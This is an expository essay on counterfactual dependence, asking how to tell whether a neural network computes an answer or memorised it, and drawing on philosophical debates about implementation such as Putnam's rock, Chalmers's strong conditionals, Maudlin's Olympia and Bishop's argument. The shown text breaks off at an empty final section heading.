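# Counterfactual dependence and how to tell whether a model computes or memorises

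## Computing, storing and three adding machines

A system's output depends counterfactually on its input when a different input would have changed the output in the right way. Philosophers use this relation to say what it takes for a physical thing to carry out a computation. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use it more practically, to tell whether a network worked out a right answer or stored it during training. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the network for problems it hasn't been tried on.

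The question of whether a machine computes or memorises arises even when it only adds small numbers. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, counting 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 as two problems. Consider three hypothetical machines that accept any of these pairs and print a number.

The partial table holds 2,000 of the sums, picked at random. If the problem is among them, the machine prints the stored sum. Otherwise it prints a random number between 0 and 198, the smallest and largest sums possible. The full table holds all 10,000 sums. The carrying machine works digit by digit. Given 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries a 1 to the tens column, adds 4, 3 and the 1 to get 8, and prints 85.

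### What right answers can and cannot separate

Suppose an examiner sets twenty problems and all twenty happen to be among the 2,000 in the partial table. All three machines answer every problem correctly, so the examiner learns nothing about how they differ. Anyone who uses a published test to assess a network is in the same position if the test's questions were among the network's training examples.

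Random problems are a much better test. The partial table gets a random problem from the 10,000 right about 20.4% of the time, because it stores one problem in five and occasionally guesses one of the others correctly. Its chance of getting ten in a row is about one in eight million. Another, simpler test is to take a problem that the machine got right and reverse the order of the numbers. The carrying machine will be right again, while the partial table has the reversed problem in its store only about one time in five.

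However, no choice of problems from the 10,000 can distinguish the full table from the carrying machine, because both answer every one correctly. This is convenient in engineering. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) reports experiments in which a very small network learned to send its inputs either to a table or to an arithmetic circuit. With the table, the network reached perfect accuracy in its first pass through the training examples; the circuit was harder to train with. The paper notes that because the table and circuit take the same inputs, one can train with the table and then swap in the circuit.

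The examiner can tell the two machines apart only by testing them on problems outside the 10,000 pairs or by opening them up. The full table has no entry for 100 + 7, but the carrying machine can answer it if its builder lets it repeat the tens step for a third column. If the examiner instead opens the carrying machine and holds the carry at 0, it gives 75 for 47 + 38. Its answers are too low by exactly 10 on all 4,500 problems whose units digits add up to 10 or more. Altering an entry in the full table spoils only one of its 10,000 answers.

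### The terms

A mathematical function pairs each input in a set, called the domain, with one output, but does not specify how to get from input to output. For a model, the domain is the set of inputs over which someone claims that the model computes the function. An algorithm is a sequence of steps that leads from the input to the output. A lookup table stores each input with its output and finds the output by matching the input. The full table and the carrying machine therefore compute the same function over the same domain using different algorithms.

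The vision scientist David Marr made the same distinction using a cash register, as the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises. The theory of addition, with laws such as commutativity, describes what the register computes. The register computes it by adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and its wires and transistors perform these steps.

Implementation is the relation between a physical system, such as a cash register or a trained network, and the abstract computation it carries out. It needs explaining because an algorithm is a mathematical object, while the system that runs it is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* surveys five families of explanation, which disagree about what must be true of physical states for them to count as computational. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*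 (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an account that focuses on trained networks. In this account, each of the algorithm's variables, such as the carry in addition, must correspond to something in the system, and changing that thing must have the effects the algorithm implies.

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, each of which combines the numbers it receives into a number that it passes on. A training procedure runs the network on a set of examples, the training data, and adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are close to the right ones, so nobody writes the network's algorithm. After training, the connection strengths stay fixed, while the numbers that the units take on change from one input to the next. These numbers, called activations, are the network's internal states. The carry is an internal state of the carrying machine in the same sense,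 since it is 1 during 47 + 38 and 0 during 42 + 35.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes that the literature has several definitions of "memorisation", a prominent one being that the model reproduces a passage of its training data word for word. Learning theorists sometimes mean something much weaker. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024), a network memorises a data set if it gives the right label for every example in it. By that standard, the carrying machine memorises any list of correct sums. The useful definition for telling computing from storing is that memorisation is success on an input that depends on that input, or a near copy of it, having been in the training data. Generalisation is success on inputs in the domain that were not in the training data.

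Storing and memorising are not quite the same. An engineer can fill the full table by running an adder 10,000 times, and the table will store every sum without any training data. If a network is trained on all 10,000 sums, the domain has no unseen pairs left for testing whether it generalises.

In practice, researchers often use a simpler convention in place of these definitions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes it as treating performance on tasks in the training data as a sign of memorisation, and performance on tasks outside it as a sign of generalisation. Both inferences can fail. A network that adds by carrying will also get its training problems right, without relying on having seen any particular one. And in many subjects, unseen problems resemble the seen ones closely enough for a shortcut to work, so high accuracy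 on them does not by itself show that the network has learned a rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, give this as their reason for studying arithmetic instead.

Liu and Lu's experiment resembles the three adding machines. They trained two-layer networks on addition that wraps round at 113, as a clock wraps round at 12. They used half of the 12,769 ordered pairs for training, a fifth for validation and the remaining 30% for a final test. Then they replaced many of the training answers with wrong ones. No rule of addition yields the wrong answers, so a network that reproduces them must have stored them. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the networks' raw output on unseen pairs was badly corrupted. But the connection strengths, taken in number order, rose and fell in waves. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, the remaining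 network was almost perfectly accurate on the unseen pairs, which showed that the original network already contained the rule as well as the stored errors.

So even a single small network may both compute and memorise. Storing is not always a fault. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that many realistic tasks need both rules and stored facts. For example, there is presumably no procedure for working out the capital of France.

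### Three things to vary, and one word for them

The literature uses the word "counterfactual" for three kinds of question. Suppose a trained network has answered 85 to 47 + 38. A tester can vary the input and ask what the network gives for 47 + 39. The tester can also vary the internal state and ask what the network would have given for 47 + 38 with a different carry. Or the tester can vary the training data and ask what a network trained in the same way, but without that sum, would have given for 47 + 38.

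*From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) finds that the word "counterfactual" lacks a clear and comprehensive definition even in the two fields that use it most. In causal inference it usually means an outcome that did not happen, and in explainable AI the inputs that would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Researchers who study the inside of networks often use it for internal states. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses it for any activation that a part of the network would not naturally take on the given input. He notes that others reserve it for inputs with a different right answer, which he thinks is too narrow.

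In his grammar example, the researcher runs the network on "The managers", records the activation of one component, and substitutes that activation while the network processes "The manager". If the network's preference shifts from "is" towards "are", the component affects the choice of verb. Copying a suspected carry from one sum into another in the same way would be an interchange intervention.

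The training-data sense is different again. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) examines how a model's predictions change if training leaves out a particular document. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) bases its measure on a similar comparison, the influence of a training example on the model's accuracy on that example. Neither measure requires looking inside the network.

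*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) uses "counterfactual" in another sense. It tests language models with "counterfactual tasks", which are familiar tasks with a rule altered, such as adding 59 + 37 in base 11. There 9 and 7 make one eleven and five left over, so the answer is 95, where ordinary addition gives 96. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) borrows the idea with two-digit sums in base 9. The prompt states the altered rule, so the input changes, but the function that the tester wants changes too. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) shows this second change by writing a task as a mapping *f<sub>w</sub>* from inputs to outputs, where *w* is the assumed world. The problem *x* stays the same and the tester replaces the default *w* with another. A carrying machine built for base 10 prints 96 however the question describes the digits,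 and so does the full table. A model can therefore fail such a task and still add perfectly in base 10, whether by carrying or by lookup.

Suppose a network has learned the full addition table, entry by entry. If the input changes from 47 + 38 to 47 + 39, its answer changes from 85 to 86, as it should. If the network is retrained without the entry for 47 + 38, it can no longer answer that sum. Two critics could therefore disagree about whether the network has the right counterfactual dependence, because one changed the input and the other changed the training data.

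### Two claims that need different evidence

"This system can add" may mean that it gives the right output throughout a domain, or that it gets its outputs by a particular procedure. Neither claim implies the other. The full table gives the right answer to all 10,000 problems but never carries. A carrying machine with a worn part still uses the column method, but it sometimes drops the carry and gives a wrong answer.

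Evidence for the claim about outputs comes from trying inputs. With 10,000 pairs, a tester can try them all. But there are 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, and trying a billion a second would take over 3,000 years, so in nearly every interesting case the evidence is a sample. A random sample is informative, because a system that is wrong on 1% of the domain has only about a one in twenty chance of answering 300 random problems without an error. But this reasoning applies only to the domain from which the tester drew the problems, and the system could still always fail on a rare kind of problem.

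The claim about procedure is harder to establish because many different algorithms, in principle infinitely many, can produce the same input-output mapping, as Michael Dawson explains in *Algorithms from Artifacts*, a LibreTexts textbook section. Dawson lists kinds of evidence, drawn from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, that can still decide between them. One kind is timing. If a calculator takes steadily longer over 9 × 1, 9 × 2 and 9 × 3, it may be multiplying by repeated addition. Another is errors. People under strain forget to carry, which suggests that they work in columns, while someone who imagines an abacus should make quite different mistakes. Sometimes one can also observe the intermediate results, as with the beads of a real abacus. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that when rival procedures produce the same behaviour, only indirect evidence about the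 states between input and output could favour one of them.

In trained networks, timing is often useless as evidence, because a standard network performs the same operations for every input of a given length. Researchers can inspect and alter a network's intermediate states, which psychologists mostly have to infer, but no label shows which of those states, if any, represents a carry.

The two claims are related. As Geiger and colleagues observe, testers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and usually want to know how it will behave elsewhere. Good evidence that a network carries digits is a better reason to expect right answers on untried sums than a run of successes whose source is unknown. But this evidence bears on outputs only indirectly, and the inference fails if the network carries only on the kinds of sum that the researchers examined.

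### Looking up is computing too

Looking up an answer is literally a way of computing it, although people often contrast the two. *What Is Working Memory and Mental Imagery?* treats a simple neural network as a programmable lookup table and describes the steps of a lookup: one block compares the input with every stored input, another chooses a location, and a third reads out what that location holds. These steps form an algorithm. They also fit the broad definition of computation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from the mechanistic school, which is the processing of states according to rules that are sensitive to differences between parts of them.

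The obvious way to build the carrying machine is with a rule for the carry and a table of the 100 sums of single digits, such as 7 + 8 = 15, which it uses once for each column. So it looks things up as well, but it stores 100 sums where the full table stores 10,000, and it can use them to add numbers of any length.

Someone who says that the full table "does not really add" could mean that it does not carry, or that it has no answers for numbers above 99. Both claims are true, but neither shows that it fails to compute addition on the numbers from 0 to 99. The philosopher Ned Block's argument about intelligence concerns whether a table large enough to hold a reply to everything one might say to it could be intelligent. To settle any such dispute, one must determine which computation the system carries out, and over which domain.

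## Must a system respond correctly to inputs it never receives?

On the simplest account of implementation, a physical system performs a computation if someone can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that both go through the same sequence. On this account, the carrying machine adds 47 and 38 because its states correspond, in order, to the 15, the carry and the 85. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this account is far too permissive, because it implies that an ordinary rock performs every computation of a certain kind. Most replies to Putnam add a condition about what the system would have done in other circumstances. Philosophers still disagree about how strong that condition should be.

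### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite set of states and rules for moving from one to the next. He starts with automata that receive no input, so the current state alone determines the next one. His example alternates between two states, A and B, going through ABABABA in seven steps.

David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes how Putnam argues that a rock runs this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam claims that the rock's total physical state, specified in full detail, never repeats, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching the rock. He can therefore group the total states of the first minute as s<sub>1</sub>, those of the second as s<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to s<sub>7</sub>, with no state in two groups. He defines the rock as being in state *a* whenever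 its total state belongs to s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>, s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>, and in state *b* whenever it belongs to s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*. Putnam matches *a* with A and *b* with B, and concludes that the rock has run the automaton.

The construction does not depend on the rock or on the choice of automaton. To make the rock "add" 47 and 38, we would pair its states in the first minute with the units digits adding up to 15, in the second with a carry of 1, in the third with the tens digits and the carry adding up to 8, and in the fourth with the answer, 85. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, traces an early version of the argument to Ian Hinckfuss, who in the 1970s used the example of a bucket of water in the sun. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly says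 that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar because some pattern of its moving molecules has the same structure as the program.

Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. If a rock carries out every computation, then either the rock has a mind or the theory is wrong, and Putnam concluded that the theory was wrong. But the same argument would make more modest claims uninformative too, because "this network adds by carrying" would be true of every network.

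### Chalmers's diagnosis

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only a trace, the sequence of states that the automaton goes through on one run. The automaton consists of rules, which also cover what would have happened on other runs. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that *a* and *b* are arbitrary jumbles of physical states, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

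To capture this, Chalmers requires what he calls strong conditionals: if the system were in state *a*, it would go on to state *b*, however it had come to be in *a*. Whenever the rock was in state *a* before the last minute, it went on to state *b*, but that is true only because Putnam chose the groups to make it so.

The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it did make. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would still have been in state *a* during the minute before, but its total states from then on would have been slightly different and might have belonged to neither group. Putnam tries to show that *a* determines *b* by imagining a being with unlimited mathematical ability who works out the rock's next state from its present one. As Chalmers points out, Putnam also lets this being know what will be acting on the rock's surface during the next minute. The being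 therefore already knows whether a cloud will come, but the question was whether the rock would reach *b* with or without one.

The rock also fails on transitions it never made. An automaton might have further states that a particular run never reaches, with rules that lead from C to D and from D to E. Putnam's mapping doesn't specify which physical states of the rock count as C. Even if someone picked a few, there would be no reason to expect the rock to go from them to a state that counts as D.

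Chalmers therefore revises the definition of implementation. There must be a mapping *f* from the system's physical states to the automaton's states that covers every automaton state. For each of the automaton's rules P → Q, any physical state that *f* maps to P must cause the system to move to a state that *f* maps to Q. He reads "must cause" as a strong conditional. On a weaker reading, a rule that starts from state C would hold automatically for any system that never enters C.

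Putnam had already objected to one kind of counterfactual, the claim that the rock would not have reached *b* had it not been in *a*. To assess that claim, one has to decide which imaginary situation without *a* is most similar to the real one, and similarity is vague. Chalmers replies that his conditionals do not involve similarity, because they cover "all (or perhaps most)" situations in which the system is in state *a*, as a law of nature covers all cases. But the conditionals make what a system computes depend partly on transitions that never happen, and Tim Maudlin and Mark Bishop have used this to argue against computational theories of consciousness.

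### A clock and a dial

Chalmers shows that a great many objects still meet this stricter standard. An object meets it if it contains a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part with many possible settings that stays at whichever one it is put in. Neither is rare, and even marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

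Take an automaton with four states and the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. If the actual run starts in A, it never reaches C or D. The dial makes room for them. Give the dial setting 1 on the actual run, and pair the successive ticks of the clock with A, B, A, B and so on. Then pair the ticks with a different sequence for the case in which the dial stands at 2:

| Dial setting | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
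|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the actual run) | A | B | A | B |
| 2 (never used) | C | D | A | B |

The object counts as being in state C when its clock is at tick 1 and its dial is at 2. From there it would reliably go to tick 2 with the dial still at 2, which counts as D, and then to a condition that counts as A. So it satisfies the strong conditional for every rule, including the two that the actual run never uses. A larger automaton may need more dial settings, but the method is the same. The only remaining problem is that the final tick has no successor, which Chalmers solves by assuming a clock that never runs out.

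He accepts the result but attributes it to the automata's lack of input. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence from each starting state until it enters a cycle, and a clock can imitate any fixed sequence. When an automaton takes input, one state can lead to several others, depending on the input. The definition then has to require that, for every combination of state and input, the system would move to the right next state and give the right output.

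The carrying machine is an automaton of this kind. It has two states, carry 0 and carry 1, and receives one pair of digits at a time. There are 100 possible pairs, so it has 200 rules, one for each pair in each state. The sum 47 + 38 uses two of them. In state 0, the digits 7 and 8 make the machine print a 5 and move to state 1. In state 1, the digits 4 and 3 make it print an 8 and return to state 0. The other 198 rules cover combinations of state and digits that did not occur in this sum.

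A clock cannot imitate an automaton whose carry depends on the digits it receives. Its second tick would have to count as carry 1 after the digits 7 and 8, but as carry 0 after the 2 and 5 of 42 + 35. The clock reaches the same second tick whichever digits arrive, and the mapping can assign only one automaton state to that tick. Changing the dial does not help, because the same conflict arises at every setting.

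Putnam conceded that a rock cannot run automata with inputs and outputs, because it lacks suitable ones. He claimed instead that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton that has that behaviour. Every machine that adds correctly would then count as carrying digits, so the claim that it carries would add nothing to the claim that its outputs are correct. Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping again covers only the inputs the system actually received. This reply is incomplete, because a system that records all its inputs can still count as implementing every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers therefore came to prefer automata whose states have several parts that can vary separately.

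### Copeland's algorithm execution account

Jack Copeland, also writing in 1996, tried to exclude walls and rocks by requiring more than the right conditionals. In his view, to compute is to execute an algorithm, and an algorithm needs an architecture, meaning the parts and basic operations it runs on. Campbell and Yang set out this "algorithm execution account" in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* to criticise it. The account starts with a complete specification of an architecture and an algorithm. A labelling scheme picks out parts of the physical system and gives a method for finding each part's label at any time. If the specification is true of the system under those labels, the system and the labels together form a model of the specification. Copeland accepts only "honest" models, in which the labels were not tailored to the run afterwards and also fit what the system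 would have done with other inputs.

*Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz, 1998) describes how these conditions deal with Searle's wall. To label the wall as a computer running Wordstar, someone must first run Wordstar on a real computer, record the contents of its registers at every step, and then attach each recorded value to some state of the wall. The real computer has done all the computing. The labels apply only for as long as the recording lasts, and they don't show what the wall would have done if a typist had pressed a different key.

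Scheutz nevertheless argues that walls pass Copeland's test as finite-state automata, if not as word processors. He treats the wall's surface as the automaton's input and the wall's interior as the automaton's state. Whatever physical state the surface is in at the tenth step counts as the tenth input character, and whatever physical state the interior is in afterwards counts as the automaton's next state. He considers Copeland's first condition met because he specifies this recipe in advance for any string of characters. He thinks the wall satisfies the second condition vacuously because his labels exist only for the string that the wall receives. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. If no physical state of the surface counts as receiving a 9 instead of an 8, the wall has no way to receive a 9, and Chalmers's reading of the conditionals excludes vacuous success for this reason.

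Campbell and Yang have a better counterexample. Copeland had denied that the solar system computes the laws of motion, arguing that one algorithm for computing them requires a register whose contents can shift one place to the right, and that nothing in the solar system resembles this. He challenged anyone who disagreed to name the solar system's architecture. Campbell and Yang answer with a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, in which the next value of each cell may depend on all the others. They imagine several rulers along each axis of space, each divided into positive and negative stretches that are finer than those of the last. Each cell corresponds to one ruler and holds a 1 if a planet lies within a positive stretch of it. With three rulers for each of two axes, the Earth's position might be 110000 at one moment and 011000 at the next, and rules for the cells that turn the first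 string into the second are easy to write. More rulers can record the other planets, and the planets' speeds and masses.

We can set up these labels without first watching the planets, because astronomers can predict their motions. The labels would also fit if something had moved the planets elsewhere. The solar system therefore seems to be an honest model of the row of cells, and so a computer by Copeland's standard. However, with rulers of any finite fineness, two positions of the Earth can share a string now and have different strings a moment later, so no rule can give the correct next string for both. Finer rulers make such cases rarer, so the conditionals hold for most positions of the planets but perhaps not for all.

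Campbell and Yang conclude that Copeland's extra conditions gain nothing, and that we should accept that every deterministic system computes some function. Critics object that this erases the ordinary distinction between computers and things like puddles. Campbell and Yang reply that a theory of mind needs a technical notion of computation, which need not follow everyday usage. Their conclusion poses little problem for someone judging an adding machine, because the partial table is no better at sums even if the solar system computes where the planets will be. Putnam's conclusion that a rock computes everything would have made it impossible to judge whether a machine adds.

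### Differences under intervention

Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation, which mentions causal relations among a program's states, could probably avoid the conclusion that his wall runs every program. His deeper objection is that 0s and 1s are not physical properties, because an observer has to assign them. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept this about the labels but deny that it holds for implementation. Calling a certain voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens a gate and changes what the circuit does later depends on the circuit. In their view, a system implements a computation when its mechanisms make systematic differences to later states under intervention. Passing through a sequence of states that someone can map onto the computation afterwards is not enough.

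A film of the carrying machine working out 47 + 38 matches the machine's trace exactly, but the carry in the film has no effect on what comes after it. If someone paints a 0 over the carry in one frame, the later frames still show an 8 in the tens column and the answer 85. Holding the carry at 0 in the machine itself changes the answer, as the examiner found.

Ma and Kanai exclude recorded traces on these grounds, as one part of a test for the kinds of computational organisation that could matter to consciousness. The whole test is stricter than a definition of implementation needs to be, because it also requires several variables that constrain one another. A strip of two metals that bends as it warms fails this requirement, even though it responds reliably to heat. An adding machine might well fail it too without being any worse at adding.

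They admit that someone has to choose the system's boundary, the states to distinguish and the interventions to consider. They argue that these choices, unlike labels, can turn out to be wrong, because they lead to predictions about what an intervention will do.

Shagrir describes an electronic gate that can be said to compute different functions, depending on how its voltages are grouped into states. The gate has two inputs and outputs more than 5 volts if both are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If only voltages above 5 count as "1", the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If all voltages above 2.5 count as "1", the output is 1 when at least one input is, so it is an OR gate. Both descriptions hold for every combination of inputs, and each correctly predicts the effect of changing a voltage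 from outside. Requiring counterfactual dependence can therefore rule out false claims about what a system computes and still leave more than one true claim. For neural networks, Geiger and colleagues discuss a newer theorem that revives the threat of triviality even when interventions are taken into account.

### Which inputs count

Chalmers leaves open how many situations a strong conditional has to cover. He hesitates between "all" and "most", and he allows an exception for extraordinary environments without insisting on one. The choice matters even for a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display, which gives 85 for 47 + 38 but shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1, because the answer needs nine digits. If someone drops it mid-sum, it may show anything or nothing. Scheutz mentions a computer that stops working properly in a strong magnetic field, and such cases make him doubt that a theory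 of implementation can require counterfactuals at all.

If the requirement covered all inputs in all circumstances, he would be right. No calculator or person would ever have added anything, because every physical device has a limit to the size of the numbers it can handle and breaks if someone hits it hard enough.

Requiring correct answers to only "most" inputs doesn't help. The calculator can handle only finitely many of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, so it still fails. Over a limited range, "most" is too lenient. The carrying machine would pass even with its carry held at 0, because it still gets 5,500 of the 10,000 problems right. Even a 99% requirement would pass a machine that goes wrong whenever the first number is 47, since it gets exactly 99% right.

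When people say that the calculator adds, they ordinarily mean that it gives the right sum for any two numbers whose sum fits on the display, provided that it is intact, has power and is not in some extreme environment. A wrong answer to 47 + 38 on an ordinary desk would count against this claim. The overflow does not, because the claim does not cover those inputs, and the fall does not, because it lies outside the claim's conditions.

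Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, builds such a restriction into the definition of implementation. Let *F* be one step of the physical system, *G* one step of the abstract computation, and Π the rule for reading the abstract state off the physical one. The system implements *G* on a domain *U* of physical states if

Π(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(Π(*x*)) for every *x* in *U*.

Under this definition, letting the system take a step and then reading its state must give the same result as reading its state and then taking the abstract step. This must hold everywhere in *U*, but the definition requires nothing outside *U*. Dehghani also requires the transitions to be stable under noise, so a match that the slightest disturbance would destroy does not qualify. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly includes sets of admissible inputs and interventions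 in its description of a physical system.

A system must respond correctly to inputs in the stated domain that it never receives, even if no one could supply them in practice. Campbell and Yang point out that a laptop would keep its dispositions on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants were ants too weak to press the keys.

A claim about what a system computes must specify the function as well as the domain. Suppose that a calculator drops the ninth digit, so that 99,999,999 + 1 gives 0. Over all the numbers that fit on its display, it computes addition that wraps round at 100 million, not ordinary addition. The addition in Liu and Lu's experiment wraps round at 113 in the same way. Whether the 0 is an error depends on which function someone claims the calculator computes.

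The claim that a system adds is worth little if the domain was chosen to fit the system's successes. The partial table adds perfectly on its 2,000 stored problems, and a card with "85" written on it adds perfectly on a domain containing only 47 + 38. Copeland's ban on labels devised after the event applies equally to domains. The maker of a calculator can work out its range from the design and print it in the manual, but a trained network comes with no such design, so anyone who claims that the network adds must specify which numbers the claim covers before seeing which ones it gets right.

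## Objections from machinery that is never used

The carrying machine has 200 rules and uses two of them to add 47 and 38. According to Chalmers, it must also have the other 198 to count as running that automaton, although they do nothing during the sum. Tim Maudlin and Mark Bishop have each argued that idle parts cannot matter in this way. Both argue against the theory that a system is conscious because it runs a suitable program, and both rely on the premise that a system's experience at a given time depends only on what is physically happening in it at that time. We can say that a machine adds without accepting this premise, but the arguments make it less clear what it means to say that a machine added two numbers on a particular occasion.

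### Maudlin's Olympia

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) tries to show that a computational theory of consciousness leads to a contradiction. The theory implies that any machine running a certain program on a certain input has a toothache, and likewise for every other conscious state. It also implies that nothing can have a toothache without performing some nontrivial computation. Maudlin adds the "supervenience thesis" that two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences over that period. If so, an inert object that has no effect on a system can neither give it a toothache nor take one away.

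Maudlin then asks how little a machine could do and still run the program. He uses Turing machines, which read and change the symbols on a tape one place at a time, following a table that lists what to do for each combination of internal state and symbol. One of them, Klara, runs the toothache program in the ordinary way. Maudlin imagines it as clockwork, though the material makes no difference to his argument. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0.

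For a given input, Maudlin can work out in advance which troughs Klara will visit and in what order. He arranges them in that order from left to right. If Klara would return to a trough, he puts a second one at the later place and joins the two with a pipe so that they share their contents. A simple arm can then travel along the row and make every change that Klara would have made. It fills troughs with a hose and empties them by knocking out their plugs, while barriers keep water out of any trough that should stay as it is. The arm does this regardless of what the troughs contain. Maudlin concludes that the arm computes at most a constant function, which gives the same output for every input, and so it cannot have a toothache.

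Maudlin next adds the machinery that the arm lacks for responding to unexpected trough contents. At each trough, a latch holds a float at the expected water level and opens when the arm arrives. A chain connects the float to a wooden block that jams the gears of a complete copy of Klara, frozen in the state that Klara would have reached at that step. If the trough's contents are not as expected, the float moves and pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and another chain stops the arm. A final copy starts if the arm reaches the end.

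Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. He counts it as being in a given program state if an unblocked copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough for that step. Since Olympia now responds correctly to any tape, it runs the program.

On the expected tape, however, the floats stay where they are, the chains hang slack, and the copies of Klara never move. Only the arm moves, and the latches open. If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one, while the arm without the machinery does not. Yet the same physical activity occurs in both cases, which contradicts the supervenience thesis.

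Maudlin also describes two smaller changes, in case removing so much machinery seems to change the activity itself. In the first, a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each copy without touching anything. If a float pulled out a wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. In the second, the chains gradually rust until they would break if anything pulled them. At some moment Olympia stops running the program, and the toothache should end, although nothing else happens at that moment.

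Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the possible reply that a difference in what would have happened is itself a difference in physical activity. Removing a few pins that the ball never comes near leaves its path, and the reasons for that path, unchanged, even though it changes where the ball would have gone after a different push. He concludes that running a program cannot be sufficient for consciousness, but he allows that it may be necessary, and that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious.

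### An Olympia that adds

Suppose an engineer builds an adding machine on the same plan, to replay the sum 47 + 38. An arm prints the answer, 85, starting with the 5. One sensor checks that the units digits are 7 and 8, and another checks that the tens digits are 4 and 3. If the units digits are not 7 and 8, the first sensor releases a carrying machine that a wedge has been holding in the carry 0 state. If only the tens digits are wrong, the second sensor releases another carrying machine, which has been held in the carry 1 state. Either machine stops the arm when it starts.

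This adding Olympia gets all 10,000 problems right. If someone jams both carrying machines, it prints 85 for every problem and is right only on the 86 problems whose answer is 85. The jam changes nothing that happens when the problem is 47 + 38.

The jam removes the machine's ability to add, and abilities often depend on parts that are currently doing nothing. For example, a building's sprinklers can lose the ability to put out a fire because someone has closed a valve, even if there is never a fire. Whether the machine computes addition over the 10,000 pairs is a question about such an ability, so the supervenience thesis does not apply to it and there is no contradiction.

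Maudlin's argument relies on counterfactual dependence as a requirement for computing, because he needs it to deny that the arm alone runs the program. *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) explains that Maudlin differs from Putnam in assuming that suitable counterfactual conditions can stop ordinary objects from implementing every automaton.

Maudlin acknowledges that properties such as intelligence, unlike a toothache, may depend on dispositions, but he argues that this does not fully solve the problem. If having a certain program makes a machine intelligent, then presumably the machine solves a particular problem intelligently when it uses that program. An Olympia that solved the problem intelligently would then solve it stupidly once someone moved the metal into place, even though it produced the same answer by the same movements. The adding version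 raises the same difficulty. We can easily accept that the jam affects whether the machine can add, but it is much harder to accept that the jam affects whether the machine added 47 and 38 this time.

### Bishop's robot

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, removes the idle parts of a program one by one. He starts from Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless a brake is on. Its transition table needs two entries for each position of the wheel, one with the brake on and one with it off. If the brake stays off, the wheel never uses half of the entries and repeats a fixed cycle with no branches.

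Bishop then imagines a robot whose program reproduces the detailed organisation of a system known to be conscious. The robot faces an unchanging red square and repeatedly reports its colour. At each point where the program could branch, Bishop deletes a branch that the robot does not take. The deletions do not change the states the robot goes through or the reports it gives. After enough of them, only one sequence of states remains, and one could use Putnam's method to match that sequence to the states of a rock.

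If the first robot has a vivid experience of red and the last has none, the experience must change at some deletion. But each deletion removes only instructions that the robot would never execute. Bishop finds it incredible that removing them could affect the robot's experience, so he concludes that the last robot has the same experience as the first. A rock that goes through matching states would then have that experience too, which he takes to refute the theory that running a program produces experience.

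His method adapts an argument by Chalmers in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time. Chalmers finds it implausible that the person's experience would fade while their beliefs and reports stayed the same.

Suppose we similarly delete the carrying machine's 198 unused rules one at a time, and it stops whenever it needs a missing rule. It still prints 85 for 47 + 38 at every stage. But losing just the rule for the digits 2 and 5 with no carry makes it fail on 154 of the 10,000 problems, including 42 + 35. Each further deletion makes it fail on at least one more, until it can solve only 47 + 38. This explains why its ability to add disappears gradually. A loss of experience would be harder to explain, because Bishop holds the input fixed and assumes that unused rules cannot affect what the robot feels.

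The abstract of Chrisley's talk *Counterfactual Computational Vehicles of Consciousness* summarises Bishop's conclusion as the objection that a computational theory on which counterfactuals matter cannot be physicalist, because it allows two states that differ only in their "non-physical (i.e. counterfactual) properties" to feel different. But the deleted instructions took up part of the robot's memory, and Olympia's gears are physical objects. In both examples the counterfactual difference comes from a difference in physical structure, even though the activity is the same.

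### Sensitivity inside the system

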